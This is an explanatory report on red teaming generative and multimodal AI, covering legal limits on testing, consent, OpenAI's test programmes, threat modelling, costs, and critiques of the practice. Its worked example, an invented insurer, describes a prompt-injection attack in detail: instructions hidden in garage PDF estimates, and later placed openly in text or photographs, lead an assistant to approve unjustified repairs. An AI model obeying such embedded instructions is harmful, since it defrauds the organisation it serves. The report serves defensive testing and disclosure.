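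A duty to assess risk is workable now, because a company can do much of the assessment without making illegal images. A duty to run direct tests would have to wait until enough testers are authorised, because otherwise companies would risk prosecution by complying. Neither duty would be enough for open models, since offenders can adapt them after release. AISI therefore wants further protection in how people train, distribute and use models.

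### What a team can learn without making illegal images

*How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, guidance from the industry group Tech Coalition, calls for testers to imitate how real offenders misuse systems while staying within the law. These aims conflict for CSAM, so teams use substitutes.

Data review is the earliest of these. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to finding, removing and reporting abuse material in its training data, and to keeping depictions of children separate from adult sexual content. Reviewers can compare files with the IWF's list of more than 3 million hashes, or digital fingerprints, though this comparison will miss any image that nobody has reported.

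A data review also can't establish what a model will do with the images that remain. A model can combine things it learned separately, an ability researchers call compositionality. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani about an experiment that used a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. The researchers automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for one of the concepts, such as pictures of children, and the model could still draw the combination. The results are preliminary, but they are a good reason not to treat filtered data as proof that a model is safe.

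Testers can also check separately whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw nude adults. Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, suggests that a model able to do both is capable of producing sexual images of children. A general-purpose generator has to draw children for storybooks and family cards, so the result often depends on whether it can draw nude adults. If it can, the developer knows that the product relies on its safeguards. The test does not show how reliably those safeguards would block a forbidden request or how realistic the result would be if they failed. If the generator seems unable to draw one of the two, the testers may not have found the request that works.

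The third substitute is to test the classifier meant to catch illegal images. A body with permission to hold such material runs the classifier on it and sends back the results, so the developer never handles the images. According to Mithani, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is the only group in the United States with federal authorisation to handle CSAM. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that waiting for feedback from authorised partners slows the work, and that Thorn would do more red teaming if the legal risks were clearer.

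OpenAI's model card for its CSAM classifier is evidence of this kind. A good score on existing images shows that the classifier recognises those images, but it may do worse on a new generator's output. The score also does not measure how often that generator produces something illegal. Portnoff (2025), in *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, a presentation on Thorn's work, lists the lack of standard evaluation datasets as another problem, which makes developers' results hard to compare.

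All three substitutes can reveal that a model is dangerous, but none can measure how well the complete product resists someone trying to make CSAM. A developer that reports good results should state which substitutes it used, but few do. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how. Mithani suggests that companies may say little because they fear legal consequences.

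### Terms of service and copyright

Outside testers face further limits even when the output is legal. A developer's terms of service may forbid the hostile requests that red teaming requires, and the developer can close the tester's account or take legal action. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or suspend researchers who report flaws. It assessed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection.

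Developers set such terms because a tester's requests can look exactly like an offender's. A written agreement made before the test can help tell them apart by naming the accounts, the systems and the permitted types of attack. In it, the company can also promise not to suspend or sue testers who keep to the rules. However, the company can waive only its own rights. It cannot make an illegal image legal or consent on behalf of a person whose face appears in a test.

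Researchers also worried that getting round a model's safeguards might violate Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the office clarified in a rulemaking that research techniques of this kind do not violate the section, though it did not grant a formal exemption. Testers who only send prompts to a model face little risk under this law, but those who plan to break encryption or bypass a login should take legal advice first.

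The 2022 Justice Department policy covers security research, but it may not extend to everything an AI red team does. A tester who extracts private data from a voice assistant is plainly studying security, while one who counts how often an image generator draws secretaries as women is not.

### Consent for real faces and voices

Testing with images of adults can be lawful if they consent. Since 6 February 2026, creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent has been an offence in the UK, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). A tester who wants to know whether an image editor will undress people can use photographs of adults who have agreed to that test. Using a celebrity's photograph without consent could be an offence even if the editor refuses, because the law also covers requests. The testing defence could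 eventually allow such a test, since it covers both creating and requesting these images.

This limits what testers can learn. An editor may treat famous people differently from strangers, either because the developer added extra protection for them or because the model was trained on thousands of their pictures. Testers can study part of the difference with harmless edits, such as putting a politician in an unusual hat, but they cannot assume the editor would handle a sexual request the same way.

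A team should get permission for the specific way it plans to use someone's voice. Someone who agrees to read sentences for an accent test has not agreed to let the team clone their voice, and someone who agrees to a clone may not want it used to ask for money in a simulated scam. Recordings of real calls need particular care because the other person on the line may not have agreed to anything.

The agreement should also cover how long the team may keep the material. Regression tests work best when the team tests every new version of a model with the same photograph or recording, possibly for years. If the person withdraws consent, the team has to find and delete the original, any clone and everything the models made from them, then replace the test case. The team can do this only if it has recorded, from the start, which files came from which person.

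## How an organisation builds a team and runs a test

Permissions and consent records have to be ready before testing starts. The organisation also has to decide when to test, who will do the testing, how many hours they need and who will fix the problems they find. OpenAI has outlined its testing programmes for two voice models, GPT-4o and GPT-Live. The programmes differ most in how early testing began and whether the final tests were run in the finished product.

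### Two programmes at OpenAI

OpenAI ran outside testing of GPT-4o in four phases, from early March to late June 2024.

| Phase | Testers | Version | Inputs → outputs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Audio, text → audio, text | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Early safety measures | Audio, images, text → audio, text | Single and longer |
| 3 | 65 | Improved safety measures | Audio, images, text → audio, images, text | Longer |
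| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the iPhone app | Audio, video → audio | Longer, in real time |

The phases had 170 places in total, but OpenAI counts just over 100 testers, so some people probably took part in more than one phase. Returning testers can tell whether an old failure has come back, and newcomers may try something the others have given up on.

Phase 1 was the best time to find a fault in the basic design, because OpenAI still had months to build a safeguard. But its tests were single exchanges, so testers needed the longer conversations of phase 2 to find out whether the model would refuse a request at first and comply by the fifth. Phase 2 was also the first in which testers could show the model a picture and ask about it aloud.

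Only phase 3 included generated images, so testers could find harmful images that the model generated in response to speech only in that phase. In phase 4, testers used the model on a phone, with live video and real-time conversation. They could look for failures that depend on timing, and they compared the final candidates with each other.

OpenAI changed both the model and the mix of modalities from phase to phase. If testers found more failures in phase 3 than in phase 2, either change or the larger number of testers could have been the cause. A team that needs to know the cause can rerun a sample of old tests on the new version before it adds a modality. In August 2024, testing was still under way on GPT-4o's API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. Finding no failures in the iPhone app would not rule them out in those companies' products, which may have different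 safeguards.

OpenAI had internal and external testers start on GPT-Live before the model had any safety training, then ran two more rounds as its safeguards improved. Testing this early shows which risks training has to remove and which the model never presented. Sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm became priorities, while the model already complied with OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation. If testing had begun after safety training, OpenAI could not have told which good results depended on that training and so might be lost in later fine-tuning.

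OpenAI says the later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust. That is less certain for emotional reliance, where GPT-Live-1 scored slightly lower than its predecessor on real users' prompts. All the rounds took place without system-level safeguards, so testers could not see how those safeguards affect a conversation. For example, GPT-Live can end a call in higher-risk cases, which might make things worse for someone who has just mentioned suicide. To see such effects, a developer would have to test the finished product, as OpenAI did in GPT-4o's fourth and last phase. The best programme would also start as early as GPT-Live's did.

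### An invented insurer and its threat model

Most organisations buy a finished model and never see it as it was before safety training. A hypothetical insurer, for example, runs its assistant on another company's model. The assistant reads photographs of damage and PDF repair estimates, speaks to claimants by phone, and can approve repairs of up to £1,000 without human review.

The insurer's threat model follows the form that Microsoft's red team uses and has three main entries. In one, a dishonest garage hides an instruction in a repair estimate. The weakness is that the model has difficulty telling instructions from data, and the impact is that the insurer pays for unnecessary repairs. In another, a stranger phones and pretends to be a policyholder. The assistant accepts a name and date of birth as proof of identity, and the stranger learns where the policyholder lives.

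The remaining entry involves no attacker. It is the most ordinary of the three and could do the most harm. A claimant who has been hurt in a crash phones from the roadside and is hard to hear over the traffic. The assistant keeps asking about the bumper when it should tell the caller to get medical help.

### OWASP's eight phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides a test into eight phases. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in more detail when the draft opened for public comment in July. The last column applies the phases to the insurer.

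| Phase | What testers do | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and scoping | Set objectives, choose people and agree the rules | Invent claimants and disconnect the payment system |
| Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Study the system's design, behaviour and defences | See how much a caller can learn about the model from its refusals |
| Surface mapping | Chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system | List the phone line, the upload page and the garages' email address |
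| Exploitation | Carry out the attacks | Submit doctored estimates and make impostor calls |
| Persistence and escalation | Check whether an attack outlasts the session or gains new powers | See whether text in one estimate affects the next claim |
| Post-exploitation and impact | Measure what was exposed and how far the damage spreads | Work out how much a garage could take before anyone noticed |
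| Evaluation and reporting | Score the findings so that others can reproduce them | Write for both engineers and claims managers |
| Post-engagement and remediation | Give each exploit a detection rule and a regression test | Alert staff when an estimate and its photographs disagree |

The manual covers multimodal interfaces as well as models, applications and agents. According to NeuralTrust's account, the draft places attacks hidden in images and audio in the exploitation phase, with jailbreaks and data poisoning. Testers of a multimodal product need to consider media earlier, when they map the system. The insurer's testers should follow a photograph from the upload page through every program that resizes, stores or reads it, because any of those programs could change what the model sees.

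The sequence also fits attacks better than accidents. An injured caller does no reconnaissance and does not try to gain new powers. Unless someone includes that caller in the plan during the first phase, the team could complete all eight phases without testing the call.

Some teams can keep reconnaissance short. The insurer's own engineers can hand over the system's design in an afternoon. After that, the only reason to continue is to find out how much an outsider could discover.

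### Choosing what to test

The insurer's three types of input and two types of output (speech and a written note on the claim) can be combined in 21 ways, not counting different languages or harms. CSET's *AI red teaming design threat models and tools* illustrates the need to choose what to test with the example of a bank, which could test either its locks or its employees' resistance to deception. A tester who carries lockpicks is ready to test the locks but may alarm the employees. Tools also limit what an AI test can cover. If the insurer buys software that submits typed transcripts, it won't learn how the assistant handles a voice over traffic noise.

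| Test cell | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in PDFs and photographs | Test | A garage can try it cheaply, and success pays |
| Impostors on the phone | Test | A successful caller gains private data |
| Injured or distressed callers | Test | A bad reply could cost a life |
| Accents and background noise | Test | Honest claimants could lose money |
| Malformed files | Test | The upload page is open to anyone |
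| Tiny changes to a photograph's pixels | Reject | Simpler attacks are available to the same people |
| Poisoned training data | Reject for now | The insurer does not train the model |
| Harmful generated pictures | Reject | The assistant produces none |
| Fake photographs of damage | Pass to the fraud department | A fixed set of real and fake pictures can measure detection |

The insurer should record which cells it rejected and why, because the reasons can stop applying. For instance, if it later fine-tunes the model on old claims, garages will have written some of the training data, so the insurer will need to test for poisoning.

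### Ofcom's four steps and the cost of a test

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, describes a process with only four steps. The organisation first assembles a team and sets objectives. The team then devises and runs attacks, and afterwards analyses the outputs. Finally, the organisation acts on the findings and perhaps publishes them. Reconnaissance and persistence are not separate steps, because Ofcom is concerned more with harmful content than with break-ins. The process covers ordinary users better than OWASP's does, because testers write personas for people who might encounter harmful material by accident.

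Ofcom estimates the cost with a fictional case. A social media service used mainly by children wants to add a chatbot that produces text and pictures, and it tests whether the chatbot will generate content that promotes eating disorders. The test personas include a child interested in exercise and celebrities, and another who already has an eating disorder. Testers write the first prompts by hand, and a language model produces variations until there are 10,000. Classifiers check the replies. The chatbot is more likely to produce distressing pictures than distressing text, and the service delays the chatbot's launch until it has added filters.

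The test takes 12 people, who do 143 days of work between them. One AI specialist works for 38 days, one specialist in the harm for 33, and ten technologists share the other 72. Running the attacks takes 55 days, or 38% of the work. Preparation takes 43 days, and analysis and reporting take 45. An organisation that budgets only for the attacks would therefore lack the money to interpret the results.

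The estimate is for a service's first exercise, and Ofcom expects later ones to cost less. It covers only one type of harm. It also leaves out computing power, which Ofcom thinks will be a small expense for most services, and repairs, which may not be. Ofcom warns that audio and video take longer to review and that reviewers miss more, so testing speech would add a lot to the estimate. If the 10,000 replies were five-minute calls, listening to all of them would take 833 hours, or about 104 eight-hour days, which is nearly three-quarters of the whole budget.

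Ofcom found no company that discloses the full cost of a real exercise, though some details are public. OpenAI had 50 experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour, which implies fees of $50,000 to $200,000. Meta had 350 people test Llama 2, about 20 of them employees. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour over eight months. These were tests of language models, so they are a poor guide to the cost of testing a voice assistant.

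The invented insurer allows 480 hours for the whole exercise, or 60 eight-hour days. It assigns 140 hours to planning, mapping and set-up, 180 to testing, 100 to scoring and reporting, and 60 to retesting after repairs. Of the 180 testing hours, 60 go to hidden instructions, 36 to accents and noise, 30 to impostors, 30 to injured callers, and 24 to malformed files. An interviewee told Ofcom that people often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of reviewing material, so the insurer divides the scoring among four people.

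### Who should do the testing

| Testers | Access | Independence | Cost | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Code, logs and early versions | Low, since testers and builders share an employer | Salaries all year | Easiest to protect |
| Contractors | Whatever the contract allows | Moderate, since the client pays and sets the scope | A fee for each engagement | Depends on the contract and on how they store data |
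| Public contest | Usually the guarded product | High, within targets the organiser chooses | Prizes, judging and a safe test environment | Lowest |
| Research partners | Varies | High if they choose their questions and can publish | Grants or gifts | Needs an agreement on disclosure |

A large company can use several of these at once. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says the company's central AI red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, one and a half times as many as the year before. Over the twelve months to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The periods differ and an operation may cover more than one product, but the central team evidently cannot attack everything. Product teams make their own basic assessments, and over 3,000 engineers attended workshops on threat modelling for agents.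 Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms with general expertise and eight firms and government institutes that specialise in dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

In July 2026, Microsoft added research partners through the External Red Team Alliance, announced in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The alliance includes gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, which the labs can spend as they choose. It also includes a network of specialists who will take part in tests that need knowledge of a particular language, region or technical field.

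The gifts put researchers' independence ahead of usefulness to Microsoft, which says it does not want to steer the research towards its products. They are also small by the standards of AI development. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI* (Pistorius, 2026) puts the University of Washington's gift at $25,000, which would buy 250 hours of testing at the rate OpenAI reportedly paid its GPT-4 testers. A company with a launch date needs the specialist network, because a university lab that chooses its own questions has no duty to answer the company's in time.

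Contests attract people a recruiter would overlook. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the most successful competitor on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The contest that began in October 2026 offered $300,000 in prizes for hijacking agents through content they read. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November.

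The public contest uses only models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan tests models without safeguards in private contests, where participants are vetted and sign confidentiality agreements, so deeper access means less openness. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. About 15,000 people have joined the community's online forum, but membership is a poor measure of how many can still find a serious flaw.

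A contest can also be narrow. Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, worked with the security company HackerOne to pay outside hackers for each failure they found in Snap's image features. According to Ofcom, Snap gave the hackers a list of about 100 prohibited images to try to produce. A fixed list makes judging easier because everyone knows what counts, but it gives hackers little reason to report harms that are not on it.

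An organisation that hires contractors has to tell real testing from a packaged list of jailbreaks. OWASP published criteria for this in its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, good signs include attacks over several turns that the buyer can reproduce, tests designed for the buyer's system, and people who verify serious findings. Bad signs include promises of complete coverage or one-click testing, severity scores that the vendor can't explain, and agent tests that examine only what the agent writes and not what it does.

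The criteria also cover confidentiality. A buyer should ask how long the vendor keeps prompts and outputs, who can see them, and whether they are passed to another company's model. None of the criteria Help Net Security describes concerns pictures or sound, so the buyer of a multimodal test should add some that do. The insurer asks each bidder how many recordings a person will listen to, and asks to see an earlier finding that depended on an image.

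The insurer chooses a mixed team. One of its security engineers leads, and an experienced claims handler judges whether an approval is plausible. It hires an AI tester, a penetration tester for the malformed files, and a former emergency call handler to write and score the roadside calls. Two bilingual callers, hired by the hour, cover accents. Working with research partners would take too long, and a contest would expose an unfinished product to strangers. After launch, the insurer might offer rewards for flaws that people find using invented accounts.

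### When to stop, and what to write down

Ofcom recommends setting a threshold in advance above which a model counts as unsafe. Without one, a team may find nothing and decide afterwards that it had tested enough, or find a problem and argue over whether it matters.

The insurer sets a rule for when to stop testing each cell. Testing for hidden instructions stops when the assistant wrongly approves a payment, or after 299 varied attempts without a wrongful approval, which would put the failure rate for such files below 1% with 95% confidence. Calls take longer, so the limit for impostors and injured callers is 59 calls each without a failure, enough to put the failure rate below 5% with the same confidence. Because 5% is still far too high for injured callers, the insurer adds a safeguard that does not depend on the test. Any mention of injury transfers the call to a person.

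Testers who stop at the first serious failure can report it for repair sooner, but they may miss a second way in, so the insurer saves the unused hours to look for one after the repair. The insurer has separate rules for ending a search and for launching. The assistant cannot launch while a critical finding is open, even if testers have used all the hours for every cell.

On the forty-first attempt, the testers get a result. They replay it and write it up.

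| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | The assistant approved a £940 repair that the photographs did not support |
| Route | Text in a garage's PDF estimate that a person would not see |
| Weakness | The model followed the text as an instruction |
| Conditions | Test version, all safeguards on, invented claimant, no real payment |
| Frequency | 6 of 20 replays, and none of 20 without the hidden text |
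| Severity | Critical, because no person reviews repairs under £1,000 |
| Owner | Head of the claims product |
| Deadline | Before launch |

The 20 replays without the hidden text show that the text caused the approval. Without these replays, the product team could argue that the assistant approves requests too readily in general. The severity depends as much on the approval limit as on the model, so the owner can choose to change either one.

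### Who fixes what the testers find

Microsoft's practice of leaving repairs to the product teams makes sense for three reasons. People who design a repair have an interest in believing it works, so someone else should try to break it. The product team knows what else a repair might damage. It also controls the budget and schedule, while a tester can only recommend a delay.

Separating testing from repair also has a drawback. The tester who spent two days on an attack knows which details mattered, and a one-page report may leave them out. Ofcom's outline allows the red team to work on the fixes, and in a small company the same person may have to do both jobs. The insurer keeps the jobs separate but has the tester explain the finding to the engineers in person. After the repair, the tester, not the engineers, decides whether to close the finding.

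Ownership matters because companies don't act on some findings. Experts told Ofcom that companies can find it hard to add safeguards after a test and sometimes skip that step because they are eager to launch. One expert thought a company was less likely to act on a failure that took more than 20 exchanges to produce, since ordinary users seldom persist for so long. That is reasonable for a minor failure such as a rude joke, but a fraudster with £940 to gain will persist, and a distressed caller may talk for an hour without trying to break anything.

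Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles, to make its Phi-3 language models safer. The aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth, and they don't expect the cycles to produce a system that nobody can break. They also warn that a repair can create new risks, and suggest that attackers and defenders may do better working together continually, which is called purple teaming because it mixes the red and blue teams.

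The insurer needs three rounds. Its engineers first add a filter that rejects any PDF with invisible text. This blocks the testers' file, but it also blocks many honest estimates, because scanning software often places invisible text behind the page image to make it searchable. The engineers then change the filter to reject only files whose hidden text differs from the visible page.

In the second round, the testers put the instruction in plain sight, worded as a routine note from the garage, and the assistant follows it. The assistant also follows the instruction when it appears on a sign in the background of a photograph. Better filters would not solve the problem, because the instruction is no longer hidden.

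For the third round, the engineers remove the model's power to approve repairs and stop trying to make it ignore the text. The assistant now extracts the parts and prices, ordinary software compares them with a price list, and a person approves anything unusual. A garage can still mislead the assistant about what needs repair, but an instruction to approve the claim no longer works. The testers replay their old files, try new ones that the engineers haven't seen, and submit 50 honest estimates to check that the insurer still pays them.

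### What should trigger a retest

Ofcom advises retesting with every major development, including before and after adding safeguards and once the product is public. For the insurer, that includes a new version of the supplier's model, a new file type or language, a change to a filter, and any new capability for the assistant. The insurer should also retest after an incident or a newly published attack on a similar product.

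Some triggers don't involve a change to the model. If the price-list software starts approving repairs of up to £5,000 without human review, a finding that the insurer had rated as minor may become critical. Someone has to reread the old reports to notice this, but they don't need to repeat the attack.

The supplier's updates are harder to handle because the insurer may not know about them. The insurer's contract should require notice of each new version and, if possible, let the insurer keep using the old one while it tests. As a precaution, the insurer also runs a small set of saved photographs, estimates and recordings through the system every week. If the results change unexpectedly, it has reason to call the supplier.

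A retest after a small change may need only the saved cases, which take a day rather than another 480 hours. A new ability needs new cells. For example, if the insurer lets claimants send video, it will have to revisit the threat model, find people who can test video and get consent for the footage.

### Where a small organisation should start

OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* advises an organisation to identify every AI system it uses and rank the risks by autonomy, data sensitivity and possible impact. It should then give each system a clear owner. An insurance broker with eight employees might find three systems: a chatbot on its website, a program that transcribes meetings, and a claims assistant like the insurer's, bought ready-made. The claims assistant ranks first because it is the only one that can spend money.

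Before testing the system, the broker should remove any powers and inputs the system does not need. If customers never send video, the broker can switch video off, and if the system handles ten claims a week, a person can approve all of them. This costs almost nothing and protects against attacks that nobody at the broker would think to try.

Next, the broker should ask the supplier what it tested, in which languages and with which safeguards on. The results may be good, but they describe the supplier's set-up. The broker's own risks come from its customers, its documents and whatever it has connected to the assistant.

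A useful first test can be small. Ofcom notes that one person, who need not be an AI expert, can carry out a red-team exercise on a few types of harm. One of Snap's safety staff was surprised that many of the hackers who got past its filters knew little about AI. At the broker, the employee who handles claims could spend two days testing the real product with genuine-looking estimates that contain mistakes, photographs with writing in the background, and calls from a noisy street. She should save every failure and rerun those cases whenever the supplier announces an update.

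The broker cannot retrain the model, so it should decide beforehand which failures would make it switch off a feature, and make sure someone in the office knows how to switch it off.

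## How mature the practice is

An insurance broker that asks its supplier about testing will probably hear that a red team has tried to break the product. The value of that answer depends on how mature red teaming is, which is different from how common it is. The practice would still be immature if every developer red teamed every product but each used a private method and nobody could repeat the results. It could also be mature in a few laboratories and rare elsewhere.

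| Test of maturity | What a mature practice would offer |
|---|---|
| Shared method | Two competent teams with the same product and aims would plan similar tests |
| Repeatable results | A second team could rerun a test and find a similar failure rate |
| Agreed measures | A 1% failure rate would mean the same thing at two companies |
| Trained workforce | An employer could recognise a qualified tester and find one to hire |
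| Independence | People the developer does not control could test the product and publish |
| Disclosure | An outsider could judge from the published account how good the testing was |

Penetration testing, which is decades older, does better on several of these measures. Public guides describe the method, testers can take recognised exams, and the payment card industry requires regular tests.

### The "security theater" argument

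In 2024, Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that using red teaming as a catch-all answer to safety concerns "verges on security theater". Security theater means visible precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, mentioned red teaming eight times and described it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities. It did not specify which flaws a test should catch, who besides the developer should take part, what resources they need, or how anyone should report and manage the results. Two companies could therefore meet the definition with very different work. One might spend an afternoon provoking rude replies, while the other spent six months testing for risks of fraud and self-harm. Both could announce that they had red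 teamed their model, and the public would be equally reassured.

To find out whether red teaming was clearer in practice than in definition, Feffer and colleagues surveyed the research literature, analysed public comments sent to NIST, and compared six exercises. These were Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used the first round to decide what to examine in the next. Some exercises looked for specific dangers, such as threats to national security, but more had a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour.

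Developers choose broad aims in the hope of getting varied attacks, but some testers with limited time kept returning to whichever type of failure was easiest to produce. Harder attacks may then go untested. Using a language model as the attacker has a similar drawback, since the classifiers that score its attempts were trained on existing datasets and detect only certain kinds of offensive reply.

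All six exercises concerned language models. Testers are probably even more drawn to easy-to-find failures when a product also handles speech and pictures, because in an hour a tester can type dozens of prompts but record only a few phone calls. A team with a broad brief could spend most of its time on text and still report that it had tested a multimodal model.

In 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, a body founded by large AI developers, conceded part of the criticism by acknowledging "a lack of clarity" about how to define AI red teaming. Practitioners' stronger answer to the charge of theatre is that their work finds real flaws and leads to repairs. Microsoft's red team, for example, works from written threat models, and its test of the video-processing service led to a fix.

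Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively "behind closed doors", and criticize only the public claims about it. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. As the critics say, an announcement of red teaming is weak evidence of safety, but it is not evidence that the work was poor. The broker, who sees only the announcement, needs more detail before relying on it.

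Feffer and colleagues propose a bank of questions that would supply the detail. Before a test, the team should state which version of the model and which safeguards it will examine, and what level of risk is acceptable. During the test, it should record how much time the testers have, what access they get, and whether their resources match a real attacker's. Afterwards, it should report what the exercise cost, who receives the findings and who has to act on them. Outsiders could then see if a team had done a bad job, even if it had answered every question.

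President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but similar wording remains in NIST's glossary. Written methods have become more detailed since then, and OWASP's eight-phase manual covers multimodal interfaces. Developers can now name a public method and explain where they departed from it, which was much harder in 2024.

### Failures outside the model

Better methods for attacking models would not satisfy another group of critics. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. It was a collaboration between the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. The researchers found that most exercises follow four steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to make it misbehave, and use the evidence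 to fix the problems and test later models. In the third step, nearly everyone relies on prompts, written by people or generated by software.

Singh and colleagues consider prompting valuable, but they argue that it misses the conditions inside the company that built the model. Prompting a model cannot reveal, for example, that nobody reads the reports or that managers set the launch date before testing began. Researchers have long examined how routine practices contribute to disasters such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Established forms of red teaming also examine such routines.

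The failures of Grok and ChatGPT's image filters raise questions that more testing cannot answer. No number of prompts could show whether xAI had missed Grok's weakness or accepted it. Mindgard had already found the flaw in ChatGPT's filters, so better attacks would not have sped up OpenAI's reply.

The second omission is the public's influence over what companies build. At public events, people evaluate a system that already exists, which Singh and colleagues call a "power asymmetry". They ask whether the public is being protected or used as a resource. For example, a company might invite actors who are worried about voice cloning to test the filter that blocks imitations, when the actors don't want the product to clone voices at all. By the time there is something to test, the company has already made that decision. Singh and colleagues do see another benefit in these events, because participants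 learn how the systems fail.

Feffer and colleagues object that red teaming already means too many things, while Singh and colleagues want it to cover more. If one exercise had to examine the model, the company and society, its report could easily become vaguer. It would be better to test the company separately, against separate criteria. For example, an outside team could submit a known, serious failure through the company's public reporting channel and measure how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to fix it. The public's influence is harder to measure, but a company could at least publish which design decisions it changed after consulting people.

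### Repeating and comparing results

The attack success rate is the most common measure in research on automated red teaming:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ all attacks attempted

Srivastava and colleagues warn that the rate is specific to one session and that an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. They suggest running the test repeatedly and treating the results as a rough benchmark. They also want testers to separate attacks that fit the product's purpose from those that do not, because mixing them can hide a serious weakness.

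Suppose testers send a bank's voice assistant 200 hostile requests, 160 of them unrelated to banking. The assistant declines all of those because it discusses only accounts and cards, but it complies with 12 of the 40 banking requests. Its compliance rate is 6% overall but 30% for the banking requests, which matter most to a fraudster. A rival bank whose testers sent only banking requests could report 15% and look worse, even though its assistant complied with such requests half as often.

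Even a carefully specified rate can be impossible to reproduce later, because products change. When OpenAI compared GPT-Live with older voice models, it used the latest versions of those models and noted in the GPT-Live card that their scores might differ slightly from those published at launch. This is a fair comparison for someone choosing between today's products, but outsiders can't use it to check the original scores.

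Measures change too. OpenAI writes that its image evaluations now focus less on whether an output matches a list of forbidden categories and more on the real harm it could do. That is an improvement, since a picture can fall into a forbidden category and be harmless. But if a developer changes its measure and its model together, it cannot tell how much each contributed to a change in the failure rate unless it scores some of the same images with both the old and new measures. The card for Images 2.5 contains no such comparison.

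Governments have started to agree on evaluation methods, but not on how to measure results. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance on best practice from a network of government institutes. The network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. They met in Seoul in July, where they also discussed unsolved problems in evaluating agents. Evaluation is broader than red teaming, though, and guidance for government institutes does not require companies to calculate failure rates in the same way.

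### What three OpenAI cards disclose

GPT-4o, GPT-Live and Images 2.5 all generate speech or pictures, but OpenAI's system cards for them differ greatly in what they reveal about testing.

| Question | GPT-4o (August 2024) | GPT-Live (July 2026) | Images 2.5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested it? | More than 100 outsiders, with their languages and fields | Insiders and outsiders, without numbers | No human red team reported |
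| When? | Four phases from March to June | Before safety training, then two more rounds | After training, with automated tests |
| What access did they have? | An internal tool, then the iPhone app | The models without system-level safeguards | The whole system, safeguards included |
| What did they find? | Examples, and measurements based partly on testers' data | Priorities for repair, without failure rates | Failure rates in nine policy areas |

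OpenAI's account of GPT-4o comes closest to answering Feffer and colleagues' questions. It shows, for instance, that nobody tested generated images before the third phase, which lets a reader ask whether that was too late. But its description of the four phases omits the hours testers worked and the number of failures they found, so a reader cannot tell whether they found fewer problems in the last phase than in the first.

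The GPT-Live card covers red teaming in one paragraph. It lists eight areas that testers examined: voices that sound like a child's, impersonation, speaker identification, sensitive traits, self-harm, emotional reliance, scams and manipulation, and changes to the sound itself. Only self-harm and emotional reliance have separate scores elsewhere in the card. The other six include most of the voice-specific risks. OpenAI had published figures for GPT-4o on speaker identification, sensitive traits and departures from the approved voice. For GPT-Live, it states that voice cloning and impersonation complied with its policies by default, but it gives no supporting evidence.

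The Images 2.5 card, by contrast, gives failure rates for each policy area, marks which differences are statistically significant, and warns about labelling errors and uneven sample sizes. But it doesn't mention people trying to break the product, so readers learn almost nothing about the search for problems beyond those already known.

None of this proves that OpenAI did less testing in 2026 than in 2024. GPT-4o was its first model to combine so many modalities, whereas Images 2.5 updated an existing product and largely inherited its safeguards. According to OpenAI's 2025 account of an earlier image generator, GPT-4o's, staff first tested its raw abilities to choose areas of focus. Vetted outsiders then attacked those areas and were allowed to develop their own jailbreaks. OpenAI may have done something similar for Images 2.5 without reporting it. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI says it ran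 several sets of evaluations on higher-risk categories involving minors but gives none of the results, so the card does not fully report its testing.

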